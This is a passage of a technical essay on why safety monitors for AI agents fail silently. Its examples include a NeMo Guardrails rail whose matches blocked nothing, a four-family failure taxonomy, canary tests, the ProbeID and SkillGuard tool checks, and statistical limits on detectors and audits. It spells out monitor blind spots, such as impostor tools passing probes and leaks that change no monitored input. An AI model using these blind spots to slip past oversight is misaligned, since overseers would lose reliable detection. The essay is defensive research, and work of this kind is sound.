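NeMo Guardrails is an NVIDIA software library for adding safety checks, called rails, to applications. One rail searches text for regular expressions, which are patterns such as "three digits, a hyphen, two digits, a hyphen, four digits" (the format of a US Social Security number). According to NVIDIA's *Regular Expression Detection Integration*, if the application's answer matches a forbidden pattern, the user is meant to get a standard refusal instead.

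In the older of the two versions that Liao compared, the detector flagged the forbidden text. But its result never reached the step that decides whether to block an answer, so the system sent the answer.

The likely reason is a fallback rule for checks that have no adapter of their own. According to NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.actions.output_mapping*, the library blocked the answer if such a check returned "false" or a number below 0.5, and allowed it if the check returned anything other than a true/false value or a number. The detector returns a record with three parts (whether any pattern matched, the original text and a list of the matching patterns), so the rule would allow the answer even when a pattern matched. NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.library.regex.actions* lists an adapter written for this detector, which returns "blocked" when a pattern matched.

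The fault was hard to notice because the fallback allowed any result it couldn't interpret. If it had blocked those results, the rail would have stopped every answer it checked, even harmless ones, and a developer would have found the problem on the first try. The fault would also have been easy to notice if the detector had returned a plain "true" for a match, because the fallback took "true" to mean safe and would have let the forbidden answers through and blocked all the others.

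NVIDIA has since removed the fallback. According to NVIDIA's *Rail Outcomes*, built-in checks now have to return an explicit decision to allow, block or transform the text, and the library no longer infers one. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* list two related fixes in the same version, 0.24.0. Before then, the library counted some safety checks as successful when it couldn't parse the reply, and its server returned a pass for some checks it couldn't run.

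NVIDIA documents one remaining gap of this sort. A check may flag an answer for changes, such as removing sensitive values, but the library doesn't make those changes when it streams the answer (sends it in pieces as the model writes it). A developer who tests the check without streaming and then turns streaming on could easily miss this.

### Four families of failure

Liao sorts the 18 cases into four families by where the path breaks. The examples in the table are invented, except the one about NeMo.

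| Family | What goes wrong | Example | Cases | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier | The evidence is missing from the field that the monitor reads | An update moves the text of emails to a new field, and the monitor keeps reading the old one | 5 | 4 |
| Adapter | The detector's result doesn't lead to a decision | The NeMo match that blocked nothing | 5 | 3 |
| Authority | The monitor relies on the wrong source when several disagree | The monitor checks the draft of an email, and the framework sends the edited version | 4 | 4 |
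| Surface | A new route or kind of content is outside the monitor's coverage | The agent can now attach images, and the monitor checks only text | 4 | 4 |

The 18 cases come from 11 groups of related projects, and some groups had failures from more than one family. Twelve cases are in Python software, and the rest are in TypeScript, Java and C#. LiteLLM, a program that forwards requests to language models, has four cases, the most of any project. Each is in a different part of the program, so they are separate bugs.

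Fourteen cases reached a point where the software enforces a rule. In five, the older version let through content that the repaired version blocks, filters or rewrites. In three, an agent kept working when the software should have interrupted it or handed over to a person. In the other six, a safety hook, a usage cap or a rule update had no effect. The strength of the evidence of harm varies across the 14. Liao observed the framework's own action in seven, a configured enforcement point in six, and in one only the effect on a program that stood in for the real recipient.

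The remaining four cases limited what a person or another program could learn. In three, evidence was missing from a verifier's input or from a safety prompt, the text that asks a model whether content is acceptable. One of the three was NeMo's other case, which involved prompts that combine text with other material, such as images. It may be the fault NVIDIA fixed in version 0.22.0, where safety prompts for image-reading models were losing some of their content. In the fourth, structured evidence was hidden from a program that used it for monitoring.

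Gaps in coverage can be far larger than these tests suggest. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that isn't in Liao's collection. It resembles a surface failure because the filters existed but didn't cover the contractors' chats. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 review every message people sent in the affected period, and it flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate tests of the models' safety. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. That is reassuring, though the result depends on how well Claude Sonnet 5 recognised harmful content.

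### Canary contracts

A monitor that raises no alarms may have nothing to report, or it may be disconnected. A developer can tell which by planting a canary, a known harmless marker that the monitor should react to. Developers also plant honeypots, but those test the agent rather than the monitor.

Liao's canary contract specifies what to send and what should happen. It has five parts:

- a pair of versions of the software, one from just before a repair and one from just after
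- the intended boundary, meaning evidence that the developers wanted the monitor to cover this kind of content
- a marker, placed only on the part of the interface that the repair changed
- a visibility check, which records whether the marker reached the monitor
- a decision check, which records whether the monitor's result led to the right action, if the case involves one.

In the NeMo case, the marker can be any harmless phrase that matches a forbidden pattern. The results are as follows.

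| Check | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Does the application work normally? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the detector match the marker? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the library block the answer? | No | Yes |

The placement of the marker matters more than its content. Suppose an update moves an email's text to a new field, but the monitor still reads the old one. If the marker is in both fields, the monitor finds it in the old field and blocks the email, so the broken monitor passes the test. A standard set of attack prompts can easily have this problem, since the same harmful text may appear in every field. Putting the marker only in the new field exposes the fault, because the monitor misses it.

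### Why ordinary tests passed

Liao compared the full contract with simpler tests on five of the cases, which came from NeMo, Invariant, CrewAI, Haystack and LangChain. In all five, the ordinary functional tests passed despite the fault. Such tests check whether the application answers a request or a tool returns a result, and a monitor that never blocks anything doesn't interfere with either.

A visibility check alone would also have missed the NeMo and Haystack faults. In NeMo, the detector matched the forbidden text both before and after the repair, so only a test that also checked what happened to the answer would have shown a difference.

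A decision check alone also doesn't show why the application blocked the marker or let it through. If the marker was blocked, a different monitor may have caught it. If it got through, the text may never have arrived, the detector may have missed it, or the adapter may have dropped the result. Recording both checks narrows down the possible causes.

False alarms can provide some evidence, without extra testing, that a monitor is still connected. If a monitor reads 1,000 independent harmless calls a day with a false positive rate of 1%, the chance of a day without a false alarm is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 1 in 23,000, so a day without any alarms would be a good reason to investigate. A very precise monitor normally raises no alarms, so their absence doesn't suggest a fault. Canaries are therefore most important for monitors like the one in the save_note example, which reads zero every day and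 would still read zero if a fault disconnected it.

### Negative controls and the forward audit

A rule for confirming faults is not much use if it also confirms ordinary code changes. Liao therefore applied it to changes that might look similar, and excluded 13 reviewed candidates that were close to a monitor's path but didn't meet the rule. Eight high-risk candidates set aside for a separate check also yielded no confirmed case, and neither did a random batch of 55 merged pull requests. (A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging accepts it.)

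The random batch of 55 merged changes suggests that false confirmations are uncommon, but it is too small to show that such repairs are rare. If 3% of merged changes were such repairs, a batch of that size would still contain none about 19% of the time. Another check of 21 candidates produced the same split as before, with 18 confirmed and three rejected. This shows that the rule gives consistent results, but it's weak evidence that the rule works on unfamiliar cases.

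The forward audit is a better test because Liao fixed the rule before reviewing a new set of changes. The first pass covered 300 recently closed pull requests, 186 of them merged. A keyword search found 27 candidates. Liao excluded 23, was still trying to reproduce three, and confirmed one, which isn't among the original 18.

So the rule can identify a case that wasn't used to design it. But one success is little evidence of how reliably it does so, and the search may have missed repairs described in other words.

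### Repaired faults and working versions

None of these numbers estimates how often monitors fail. The collection misses monitors that are still disconnected, because it includes only faults that somebody noticed and repaired in public. The catalogue of reward hacking is similarly limited to hacks that somebody recognised. The one confirmed case among 300 pull requests isn't a failure rate either, because it counts repairs, and a project that never checks its monitors would have no repairs to count.

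The version pairs are also limited evidence about monitors that *stop* working, because each pair compares a broken version with the repaired one that followed and doesn't include an earlier version in which the monitor worked. Liao classes nine of the 18 repairs as restoring a boundary that was already established. Eight others closed gaps in how a policy covered something new, so in those cases there may never have been a working monitor to break. The remaining case tests only the changed logic, separately from the rest of the framework. Both kinds of failure are equally bad for a company that relies on the monitor, but only a fault that appears after a successful check is an example of a valid proxy becoming invalid.

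A developer can still use the method to catch such a fault by running the same canaries before and after every update, rather than comparing a broken version with its repair. If a marker that used to trigger a block no longer does, the update has probably broken the path. The developer needs a canary for every route that evidence can take, so someone has to notice any routes the update has added.

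### What a passing canary leaves open

A passing canary test shows that the monitor still receives a known piece of evidence by a particular route and acts on it. This rules out a disconnected field or missing adapter on that route. None of the reward hacking detectors would rule out those faults. The test doesn't show that the evidence still indicates danger, or that its absence still indicates safety.

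The company in the save_note example could test its count of outside calls every morning by having the agent email a marker to one of the company's own addresses. The count goes to one and the alarm sounds. The test passes both the day before and the day after the update, because the update affects neither the email tool nor the monitor. The company can then be fairly confident that a count of zero for the rest of the day isn't due to a broken connection, but twenty private notes still leak after the update.

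Putting the marker in a note doesn't help if the company keeps the old contract. Under that contract, a save_note call should raise no alarm, because notes used to stay on the local disk. The call still raises no alarm after the update, and the canary passes because the expectation is out of date.

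## Testing what a tool does against a trusted record

A canary shows whether a monitor still reacts to a known marker, but not whether a tool still does what it did when the company approved it. The company can check the tool with a probe, which is a test call whose answer it compares with one it recorded earlier. Comparing descriptions missed the changes to the Git and DBHub servers in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, whereas a probe runs the actual program. The company has to keep its own record because the public MCP registry doesn't even store tool definitions, as Kraishan found.

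### How ProbeID compares a tool with its record

*ProbeID*, an October 2026 preprint by Guanxing Chen and colleagues, turns this idea into a procedure for a host that has to pick a trusted tool from several candidates, some of which may be impostors with a copied description.

1. While people still trust the tool, the host generates probes from its schema (up to 512 in the main experiment) and stores the answers. The probes include extreme values, permitted options, and calls with and without optional fields.
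2. Later, before an agent uses the tool, the host secretly picks a random sample of the stored probes and sends it to every candidate.
3. The host removes volatile fields, such as timestamps and request numbers, from the old and new answers.
4. It computes a distance from 0 to 1 between each new answer and the stored one, then averages the distances for each candidate.
5. It accepts the candidate with the smallest average. It abstains if even that average is too large, or if the runner-up is almost as close.

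Suppose a unit converter returns four fields (an amount, two unit names and a result), and an impostor gets only the result wrong. One field in four differs, so the distance is 0.25. A missing field counts as different, and an error in place of a successful answer gives a distance of 1. A simpler comparison, exact equality, gives a distance of 1 if anything differs.

The sample has to be secret because an impostor with access to the probes could answer them correctly and get everything else wrong. If an impostor behaves correctly on 90% of inputs and can't predict the probes, the chance that 16 random probes all miss its bad behaviour is $0.9^{16}$, or about 19%. With 44 probes, it is about 1%.

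In a test with recorded answers from real tools, Chen and colleagues added eight impostors for each genuine tool. Methods that compared descriptions found the genuine tool 11% of the time, no better than chance. ProbeID found it 95.6% of the time, and whenever it missed, an impostor had given the same answers as the genuine tool to every available probe. Checking answers for exact equality did equally well in a similar test, so most of the benefit comes from running the tools, not from the particular distance measure.

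### How many probes are enough

The probability that ProbeID's nearest candidate is a wrong one is at most $\delta$ if

$$m>\frac{2}{\gamma^2}\log\frac{2(n+k)}{\delta}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of probes sent to each candidate, $n$ is the number of tools in the registry, and $k$ is the number of impostors added to it. There are therefore at most $n+k$ candidates. The margin $\gamma$ is the smallest amount by which a wrong candidate's expected distance from the record exceeds the right tool's. The logarithm is natural.

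The bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality. An average of $m$ independent values between 0 and 1 differs from its expected value by $\gamma/2$ or more with probability at most $2e^{-m\gamma^2/2}$. Multiplying this by $n+k$ bounds the chance that any candidate's average is off by that much, and setting the product to $\delta$ gives the formula. If none is, the right tool has the smallest distance.

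For ten candidates and $\delta=0.05$, the logarithm is $\log 400$, or about 5.99. If the margin $\gamma$ is 0.5, the host needs more than $8\times5.99=47.9$ probes, so 48 are enough. If $\gamma$ is 0.1, it needs 1,199. The host sends every probe to every candidate, so it makes 480 calls in the first case and 11,990 in the second. The number of candidates affects the number of probes much less than the margin does. With 100 candidates and a margin of 0.5, 67 probes are enough.

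The guarantee has several conditions:

- The right tool is among the candidates, and its record is trustworthy. If an attacker had already altered the tool when the host recorded its answers, ProbeID will accept the altered behaviour.
- The host draws the probes at random from the same collection of inputs for which the margin holds.
- A tool's answer to one probe doesn't depend on earlier probes.

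The last condition excludes tools that keep state between calls. When Chen and colleagues tested a tool that adds to a running total on every call, the genuine tool never matched its own record in 30 trials. Starting a fresh copy for each series of probes solved the problem in practice, but the guarantee still doesn't cover such tools.

A company also can't know $\gamma$ in advance, because it depends on what an impostor or an update does. When ProbeID can abstain, $\delta$ limits wrong decisions as a share of all checks, including those where it abstains. If $\delta$ is 5% and ProbeID reaches a decision in only 10% of checks, up to half of its decisions could be wrong.

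An update to an installed tool is a different case, because there is only one candidate and the right tool may be gone. ProbeID then accepts the tool if its average distance is at most $s+\varepsilon$, where $s$ is the average distance between two recordings of the trusted tool and

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

For a tool that always gives the same answers, $s$ is 0. With $\delta=0.05$, the threshold is 0.06 for 512 probes and 0.51 for 7. For a single probe it is 1.36, which is more than the largest possible distance, so the tool always passes the check.

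### Eleven weeks with 59 real tools

The seven tools whose answers changed while their version numbers stayed the same come from a census of 59 tools on 16 published servers. Chen and colleagues recorded the tools' answers and repeated the same calls eleven times over eleven weeks. They counted a tool as changed only if its answers varied more than they normally did, and they excluded three changes caused by their own test setup.

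None of the seven changes is evidence of malice. Three of the tools report on the weather, which had changed. Three others worded their error messages differently after the same server versions were reinstalled, apparently because the servers' software accepted a wide range of versions of a helper library and the reinstallation fetched a different one. The seventh tool recommends pages from Amazon's cloud documentation. Its distance from the record rose from 0.10 after a day to 0.54 after 22 days and 1.00 after 55, probably because the online service it uses changed. Keeping a server at the same version therefore doesn't prevent changes in the libraries or online services it depends on.

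The census is weak evidence of how often tools change in general, because the researchers chose reputable servers that needed no access key. Ten of the tools also answered every probe with an error, so their stable answers show little about what they do.

Comparing all the recordings can reveal changes that don't trigger an alarm. Chen and colleagues applied a fixed rule to the last recording, using exact equality and up to 32 probes per tool. The rule refused only three of the seven changed tools. Three of the other four had only one recorded probe, and the fourth had varied so much from the start that no difference could exceed its threshold.

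### Wrong values in successful tasks

Chen and colleagues also tested whether ProbeID protects an agent while it carries out tasks. They took 16 tasks from MCP-Bench, a benchmark for agents that use tools, and replaced four servers for mathematics, unit conversion, medical calculation and scientific computing. The replacements kept the old names and descriptions, but some of their tools returned wrong values. To identify the wrong values, the researchers later sent each of the agent's calls to the genuine server and compared the answers.

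| With replaced servers | No check | ProbeID, up to 512 probes |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that returned wrong values | 93 of 1,476 | 20 of 1,159 |
| Tasks that received wrong values | 15 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Calls refused | 0 | 102 |
| Task success | 100% | 100% |

ProbeID refused no calls when the servers were genuine. In each of three complete repetitions, 15 tasks were affected without the check and 9 with it, though 16 tasks on four servers is a small test.

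Task success, the proxy for useful work in this experiment, stayed at 100% when the values became wrong because it measured only whether a task appeared complete. An agent that receives a wrong body mass index in the right format can still finish its report, and a reader who doesn't know the right value has no obvious reason to object. The judge model's average completion scores were no lower with the replaced servers than with the genuine ones. The judge was the same language model as the agent, so a different judge might have been more critical.

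All 20 remaining wrong values came from two tools. One calculates the determinant of a matrix the agent has stored under a name. The probes used names of matrices that nobody had created, so the genuine tool and its replacement both reported that the matrix didn't exist. The other tool converts several quantities at once. Its schema was so complicated that the probe generator produced only seven different calls, and none of them used a conversion that the replacement got wrong. Both replacements had a distance of zero, so sending the same probes more often would not have helped.

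Someone who understands these tools could write better probes, such as one that creates a matrix before requesting its determinant. A probe with an argument that begins with a hyphen would distinguish the old release of the Git server from the corrected one, but a generator that uses only the schema is unlikely to produce one.

More probes do help when they reach the difference but the distance is small. A replaced conversion tool typically got one field of a longer answer wrong, which gave a margin of only 0.13 to 0.18. Comparing answers by exact equality raised the margin to between 0.65 and 0.88. With at most 32 probes per check, this comparison left 22 wrong values in 8 tasks, about the same as before, and cut probe calls from 126,428 to 8,412. However, the researchers chose this setting after seeing earlier results, and exact equality works badly for tools whose answers naturally vary.

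### Effects that don't appear in the answer

Even a perfect set of probes can't detect an effect that doesn't change the tool's answers. Chen and colleagues give the example of a tool that answers every call correctly but secretly sends the user's message history elsewhere. In the save_note example, both the original and updated versions of the tool confirm that the note was saved, so the distance is zero even though private notes leak.

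A probe can reveal a side effect if a later answer depends on it. In one experiment, an impostor ignored any attempt to overwrite a stored value, and the researchers exposed it by reading the value back. Reading back a note saved with save_note doesn't show whether it was published, because publishing doesn't change the text.

Chen and colleagues recommend using a sandbox, a closed copy that can't affect real files, to test tools that write data. This is necessary because the test would otherwise put 512 notes in a real folder. But a sandboxed copy of save_note may not be connected to the web server that publishes the real folder, in which case the leak wouldn't occur during the test.

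### Has something changed, and does the change matter?

ProbeID can also reject harmless changes. In another study with 38 tools, Chen and colleagues simulated three kinds of legitimate update. ProbeID accepted changes in number format and field order because it standardises both before comparing answers. It rejected all 16 tools whose answers changed because of reworded error messages, and five of the seven local tools that gained an extra field. Someone must then check each rejected tool and record new answers.

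Such work could be needed often, because tools change. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), a study of how agents cope with changes to MCP servers, found that developers had modified 32.5% of the servers' original tools by the latest versions and removed another 22.1%.

A more sensitive threshold makes this trade-off worse. Chen and colleagues later tried one that caught every harmful replacement whose answers to the probes differed from the record, but it also refused every legitimate update that changed an answer. ProbeID's only information about which differences matter is its list of volatile fields. That list can be wrong, because it includes the field "date", which is irrelevant when it records the time of a call but essential in an appointment. In one test, ProbeID could not distinguish 40 altered tools from the genuine ones because it had removed every field that had been changed.

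Other systems try to assess whether a change matters. *MCPShield* (2026), a security layer for agents that use MCP, has a language model rate changes in a tool's behaviour from 1 to 5. The model may give a high rating only if the behaviour conflicts with the tool's description or has risky side effects. Possible warning signs include new network connections and file writes, which ProbeID would miss if the tool's answers stayed the same. The schema rule of Ameur and colleagues makes a similar distinction by ignoring a new description but stopping an update that widens an agent's authority.

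### Checking only what a procedure depends on

*Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Linfeng Fan and colleagues, May 2026) presents SkillGuard, a tool that checks agent skills, which are reusable procedures. SkillGuard identifies what a skill needs to work before it looks for changes. For example, a skill still works when its link to a tutorial is dead, but it fails if the agent has to call a service whose address is dead.

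SkillGuard searches the skill for web addresses, version numbers, settings and similar details. A language model then labels each as operational (the procedure depends on it) or incidental, and adds assumptions that a text search would miss, such as the expected format of an answer. SkillGuard calls this list the skill's contract. It ignores the incidental details and compares the operational ones with a list of known changes or with live evidence, such as the current entry in a package registry.

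To test it, Fan and colleagues built a benchmark of 880 cases. It contains 174 harmful changes that a language model proposed and others checked, and 107 real ones from package registries and change logs. The other 599 are controls that should not raise an alarm. Of these, 49 change nothing, 300 change only the formatting, and 250 change a value without affecting the procedure.

With all five language models tested, every alarm SkillGuard raised was correct (100% precision). It caught 76% of the known harmful changes with the best model and between 24% and 62% with the other four. It raised no alarms on the 599 controls. A simpler system that tested every detail, whether or not the skill depended on it, had a false positive rate of 40% and caught only 30% of the changes.

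The 76% recall probably rests on far fewer cases than the benchmark's size suggests. A breakdown by type covers only 42 changes, and SkillGuard caught 32 of them, which also comes to 76%. The precision is uncertain too. SkillGuard raised no false alarms on the 250 controls with changed values, which are the hardest, but that result is compatible with a false positive rate of up to 1.5%. At that rate, if 1% of checks involved a harmful change, only about one alarm in three would be correct.

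SkillGuard performed worse in a live test on 49 real skills, where it had no list of known changes. The researchers had decided beforehand that 22 of the skills were out of date. SkillGuard flagged 14, 12 of them correctly, for a precision of 86% and a recall of 55%. The researchers later decided that the other two flags were also correct, but kept the original figures. One of those two was for a redirected documentation page, which the paper elsewhere gives as an example of a change that may be harmless, so even the people who designed the test can find it hard to say which changes matter.

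SkillGuard's labels can also be wrong. Two people labelled 200 details independently of SkillGuard and settled their disagreements. SkillGuard had recognised 83.4% of the details they labelled operational. It would never check the other 16.6%, so changes to those details could not raise an alarm.

A change matters for a safety proxy if harm can now occur alongside a reading that used to rule it out. Whether a change matters is a separate question from whether a probe would detect it, as four possible changes to the note software show.

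| Change to the note software | Would answers to probes change? | Does it matter for privacy? |
|---|---|---|
| Developers reword an error message | Yes | No |
| Saving a note becomes slightly faster | No | No |
| The folder goes on the web, and the confirmation includes its address | Yes | Yes |
| The folder goes on the web, and the confirmation stays the same | No | Yes |

ProbeID would raise an alarm in the first and third rows if its probes reached the changed answers and the distance was large enough. SkillGuard's approach could prevent the false alarm over the error message if the company had a contract for save_note that included the condition "nobody outside the company can read the notes folder". SkillGuard would be unlikely to find that assumption on its own, because skills that use save_note don't need to specify who can read the folder. In the last row, even a complete contract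 wouldn't raise an alarm unless someone also collected evidence about who can read the folder.

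## What no detector can see, and what checking outcomes adds

The reward hacking detectors could not have caught the save_note update, because it changed none of their inputs. No detector, however well designed, can do better than chance when its inputs stay the same. The proof also shows what kind of extra evidence would help.

### A limit on every detector

Let $P$ be the distribution of the records a detector reads before a change, and $Q$ their distribution afterwards. For any detector, let $A$ be the set of records that raise an alarm. The false alarm rate is then $P(A)$ and the detection rate is $Q(A)$. If $P = Q$, the two rates are equal, so a detector that raises a false alarm on 1% of days before the change also raises an alarm on 1% of days after it.

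When the distributions differ, the total variation distance measures how far apart they are:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\max_{A}\,|Q(A)-P(A)|=\frac12\sum_x|Q(x)-P(x)|.$$

The maximum is over all sets of records. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no record can occur under both. Since the detector's own alarm set is one of the sets in the maximum,

$$Q(A)-P(A)\le \mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

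If the distance is 0.1, a detector with a false alarm rate of 1% has a detection rate of at most 11%. This limit also applies to randomised detectors, because their rates are averages over detectors that are each subject to it. More sophisticated processing of the record can't raise the limit, because a summary, a suspicion score or a judge model's verdict contains no information about the change beyond what is in the record.

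More data doesn't make the save_note update easier to detect, because the distance is 0 for a day's calls and for a year's. More data does help if the agent learns to paste private notes into web searches. Then 2% of the calls change from saving a note to searching, so the distance is 0.02 for a single call. For $n$ independent calls it is $1-0.98^n$, which passes 0.999 at 342 calls.

Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, tested this limit on photographs. The detector pooled estimates of how likely a classifier was to be wrong about each of 10,000 images. Its AUROC was 0.955 when the images were corrupted, but exactly 0.5 when the images stayed the same and their correct labels changed.

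*Post-Audit Mirage* (Behera and Payal, 2026) applies a standard argument of this kind to the approval of agent updates. Suppose a safe update and a harmful one produce identical audit records, and an auditor can approve, reject or abstain. The auditor makes an error by rejecting the safe update or approving the harmful one. Because the records are identical, the auditor has the same probability of making each decision for both updates. If the auditor abstains with probability $r$, the two error probabilities add up to $1-r$, so at least one of them is $(1-r)/2$ or more. For example, an auditor who abstains 20% of the time has an error rate of at least 40% on one of the two updates.

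### Learning to flag unfamiliar inputs

Research on out-of-distribution detection has found related limits. The task is to learn from normal data alone and then flag inputs from anywhere else. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues asked when this is possible. They call the task learnable if a single algorithm's expected error approaches the best achievable error as its sample of normal data grows, for every pair of normal and abnormal distributions in a given class.

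If the class contains every possible pair, the task isn't learnable, because normal and abnormal inputs may overlap. The task can be unlearnable even when they never overlap. Fang and colleagues conclude that we should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) later proved similar results with AUROC as the measure of success.

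Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. They let the amount of normal data needed depend on the particular distributions, whereas a stricter definition requires one amount that is enough for the whole class of distributions. Detection still isn't always learnable when normal and abnormal inputs don't overlap, because any finite sample of normal data is compatible with infinitely many boundaries between the two. But it becomes learnable if every abnormal input is more than a known distance $\tau$ from every normal one. A detector can then accept any input within $\tau$ of a normal example and flag all others. It never misses an abnormal input, and its false alarms become rarer as the examples cover more of the normal region.

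That assumption may be reasonable for a self-driving car that was trained in sunshine and then has to drive in snow, but it fails for save_note, because a call that leaks a note after the update can be identical to one that was harmless before it.

### Concept drift without labels

The same limit applies to detecting concept drift (here, a change in P(Y | X)) without labels, as *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) explains. *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) shows that detectors that only compare inputs miss every change in P(Y | X) that leaves P(X) unchanged.

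Researchers still build label-free detectors, partly because the inputs and their meaning often change together, as *Time to Retrain?* (2024) notes. Assumptions can also make up for missing labels. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) gives an example in which each outcome keeps the same mix of inputs and only its frequency changes. Under that assumption, if leaking calls had always looked different from harmless ones, a rise in leaks would be visible in the calls. The save_note update violates the assumption by turning previously harmless calls into leaks.

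A guarantee against false alarms can even mean that a detector will usually miss such a change. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, built a label-free detector for models that classify rows of a table. They prove that if a new batch has the same input distribution as the old ones, the chance of an alarm is at most about $\alpha$, a level the user chooses. This condition still holds when only the correct answers have changed, so with $\alpha$ at 5%, the detector will miss the change at least about 95% of the time.

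A large distance between distributions doesn't prove harm either. Nguyen and colleagues show that two changes with the same total variation distance can have opposite effects on accuracy, depending on whether cases move towards or away from the ones the model gets wrong.

### Evidence of effects and notice of changes

Getting around the limit requires evidence that does change. For save_note, the company could have a computer outside its network try to open the notes folder once a day. The attempt fails before the update and succeeds afterwards, so the distance is 1 and a single attempt is enough. This check is easy to run, but someone has to think of it, and other tools can leak in other ways. Recording all outgoing traffic would catch more kinds of leak, but it takes storage, creates another copy of private data and still misses a leak from a supplier's server. The probes in *ProbeID* add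 a tool's answers to the evidence, but they can't expose a replacement whose answers match on every available probe.

Some effects also take time to appear. Sanderink studied a model that ranks stocks, mainly by their expected returns over 20 days. Pooled uncertainty scores separated bad trading days from good ones with an AUROC of only about 0.55. An index based on the accuracy of earlier rankings reached 0.72, but it could use a ranking only once the returns were known. In a simulation, a strategy that paused trading when the index was low earned less for its risk than one that never paused.

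Alternatively, a company can require its suppliers to announce changes, and stop relying on a proxy after each change until someone revalidates it. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) lists changes to tool versions and schemas among the signals to monitor in agent systems. A notice shows only that something has changed, so the new validation has to measure the effects. Revalidation gets expensive if suppliers update their software every week, and the approach fails if a supplier forgets to send a notice. Notices that cover only schema changes would also miss an update that changes the code but not the schema.

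### Auditing real outcomes

With a random audit, nobody has to predict which tool will fail. The company picks some of the agent's calls at random and finds out what each one actually did. If a share $p$ of calls leak private data, the chance that $n$ independent audits find no leak is $(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the company needs

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

After the save_note update, 2% of calls leak, so 149 audits are enough. If only 0.1% leaked, it would take 2,995 audits. The table is based on five minutes per audit.

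| Share of calls that leak | Audits for a 95% chance of finding a leak | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 149 | 12 |
| 1% | 299 | 25 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 250 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 2,496 |

The same calculation shows the limits of a clean audit. If 149 audits find nothing, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than about 2% of calls leak. At 1,000 calls a day, that could still mean almost 20 leaks daily.

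Auditors can save a lot of work if they know where to look. Only the 20 daily notes with private data can cause a privacy leak, and after the update all of them do, so auditing any one of them would reveal the problem. However, an audit limited to these notes would miss any private data that the selection rule didn't recognise, so it makes sense to choose some of the audited calls at random from all calls.

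The number of leaks before discovery depends on the share of calls the company audits. If it audits a random 15% of calls, each leak has a 15% chance of being in the sample. On average, it takes about seven leaks for the audit to find one, whether the leaks happen in one morning or over a year.

### When the audit uses another proxy

All of this assumes that the auditor can recognise a leak. An auditor who only confirms that each note is on the local disk will pass every call after the update, and so will a judge model that only rereads the agent's record. If the audit recognises a share $s$ of the leaks in its sample, $p$ in the formula becomes $ps$. If $s$ is zero, no number of audits is enough. If $s$ is 50% and the leak rate is 2%, the company needs 299 audits, compared with 149 if the audit recognises every leak.

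Missing outcomes can have a similar effect. Behera and Payal designed a monitor that collects new data on harm after an update, but its guarantee assumes that missing outcomes are unrelated to harm. If a server's log tends to fail when the server publishes a file, the audit will mostly cover the calls that went well.

### Testing repeatedly without too many false alarms

When the company's limit is zero leaks, one confirmed leak is enough to show that the limit has been exceeded. Repeated testing becomes a statistical problem if the audit makes mistakes or if some rate of harm is acceptable. A daily test with a 5% false alarm rate has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days, if the days are independent. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) instead uses simulations to choose a threshold that gives a 5% chance of a false alarm over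 a whole run.

Sequential tests control the false alarm rate over any length of time. One type uses a running score, called an e-process, that behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. Suppose audits wrongly flag 5% of harmless calls, and the company fears an update that would raise the flagged share to 50%. The score starts at 1. Each flagged call multiplies it by 0.5/0.05, or 10, and each clean call by 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53. While nothing is wrong, the average multiplier is

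$$0.05\times10+0.95\times\frac{0.5}{0.95}=1,$$

so the score doesn't grow on average. The probability that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. If the alarm sounds at 20, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, even if the company looks at the score after every audit and stops when it likes. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses the same threshold, and its guarantee holds even if auditors choose new test cases based on earlier results.

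This freedom makes decisions take longer. Behera and Payal's monitor approves an update only if the whole confidence interval for the harm rate is at or below a limit, and rejects it if the whole interval is above the limit. When it tracks a single group of people, it allots $\alpha/(n(n+1))$ of the permitted error to the $n$th outcome, and these amounts add up to $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ at 5%, the interval after 149 outcomes extends 21 percentage points to each side of the observed rate, versus 11 points for a comparable test done only once.

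In simulations with a 15% limit on the harm rate, the monitor met Behera and Payal's reliability standard within 20,000 attempted observations in only four of 18 settings. It needed more data when the harm rate was close to the limit, when harm affected a small group, or when outcomes were missing.

The basic limit also applies to a sequential test. If the test reads only the save_note calls and has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, it has at most a 5% chance of ever raising an alarm about the update.

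### Harms that are too severe or too rare

In the example with the running score, the first flagged call raises the score to at most 10, so the alarm can't sound before the second. This delay may be acceptable if each flagged call leaks a phone number, but not if the first one deletes a hospital's only copy of its records. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines recorded runs of agents that use tools, and concludes that statistical monitoring alone isn't enough over short periods. Developers also need to restrict what an agent can access and check its actions as it runs.

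Very rare harms are hard to find by auditing, even when each one is tolerable. If one call in a million causes harm, it takes about three million audits to have a 95% chance of finding a case. Restricting access is often more practical than auditing at that scale. If the company had kept the notes folder on a machine with no route to the internet, the update couldn't have published it. Someone would still need to check from time to time that the machine was isolated.

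### A judge that knows the goal and sees the effects

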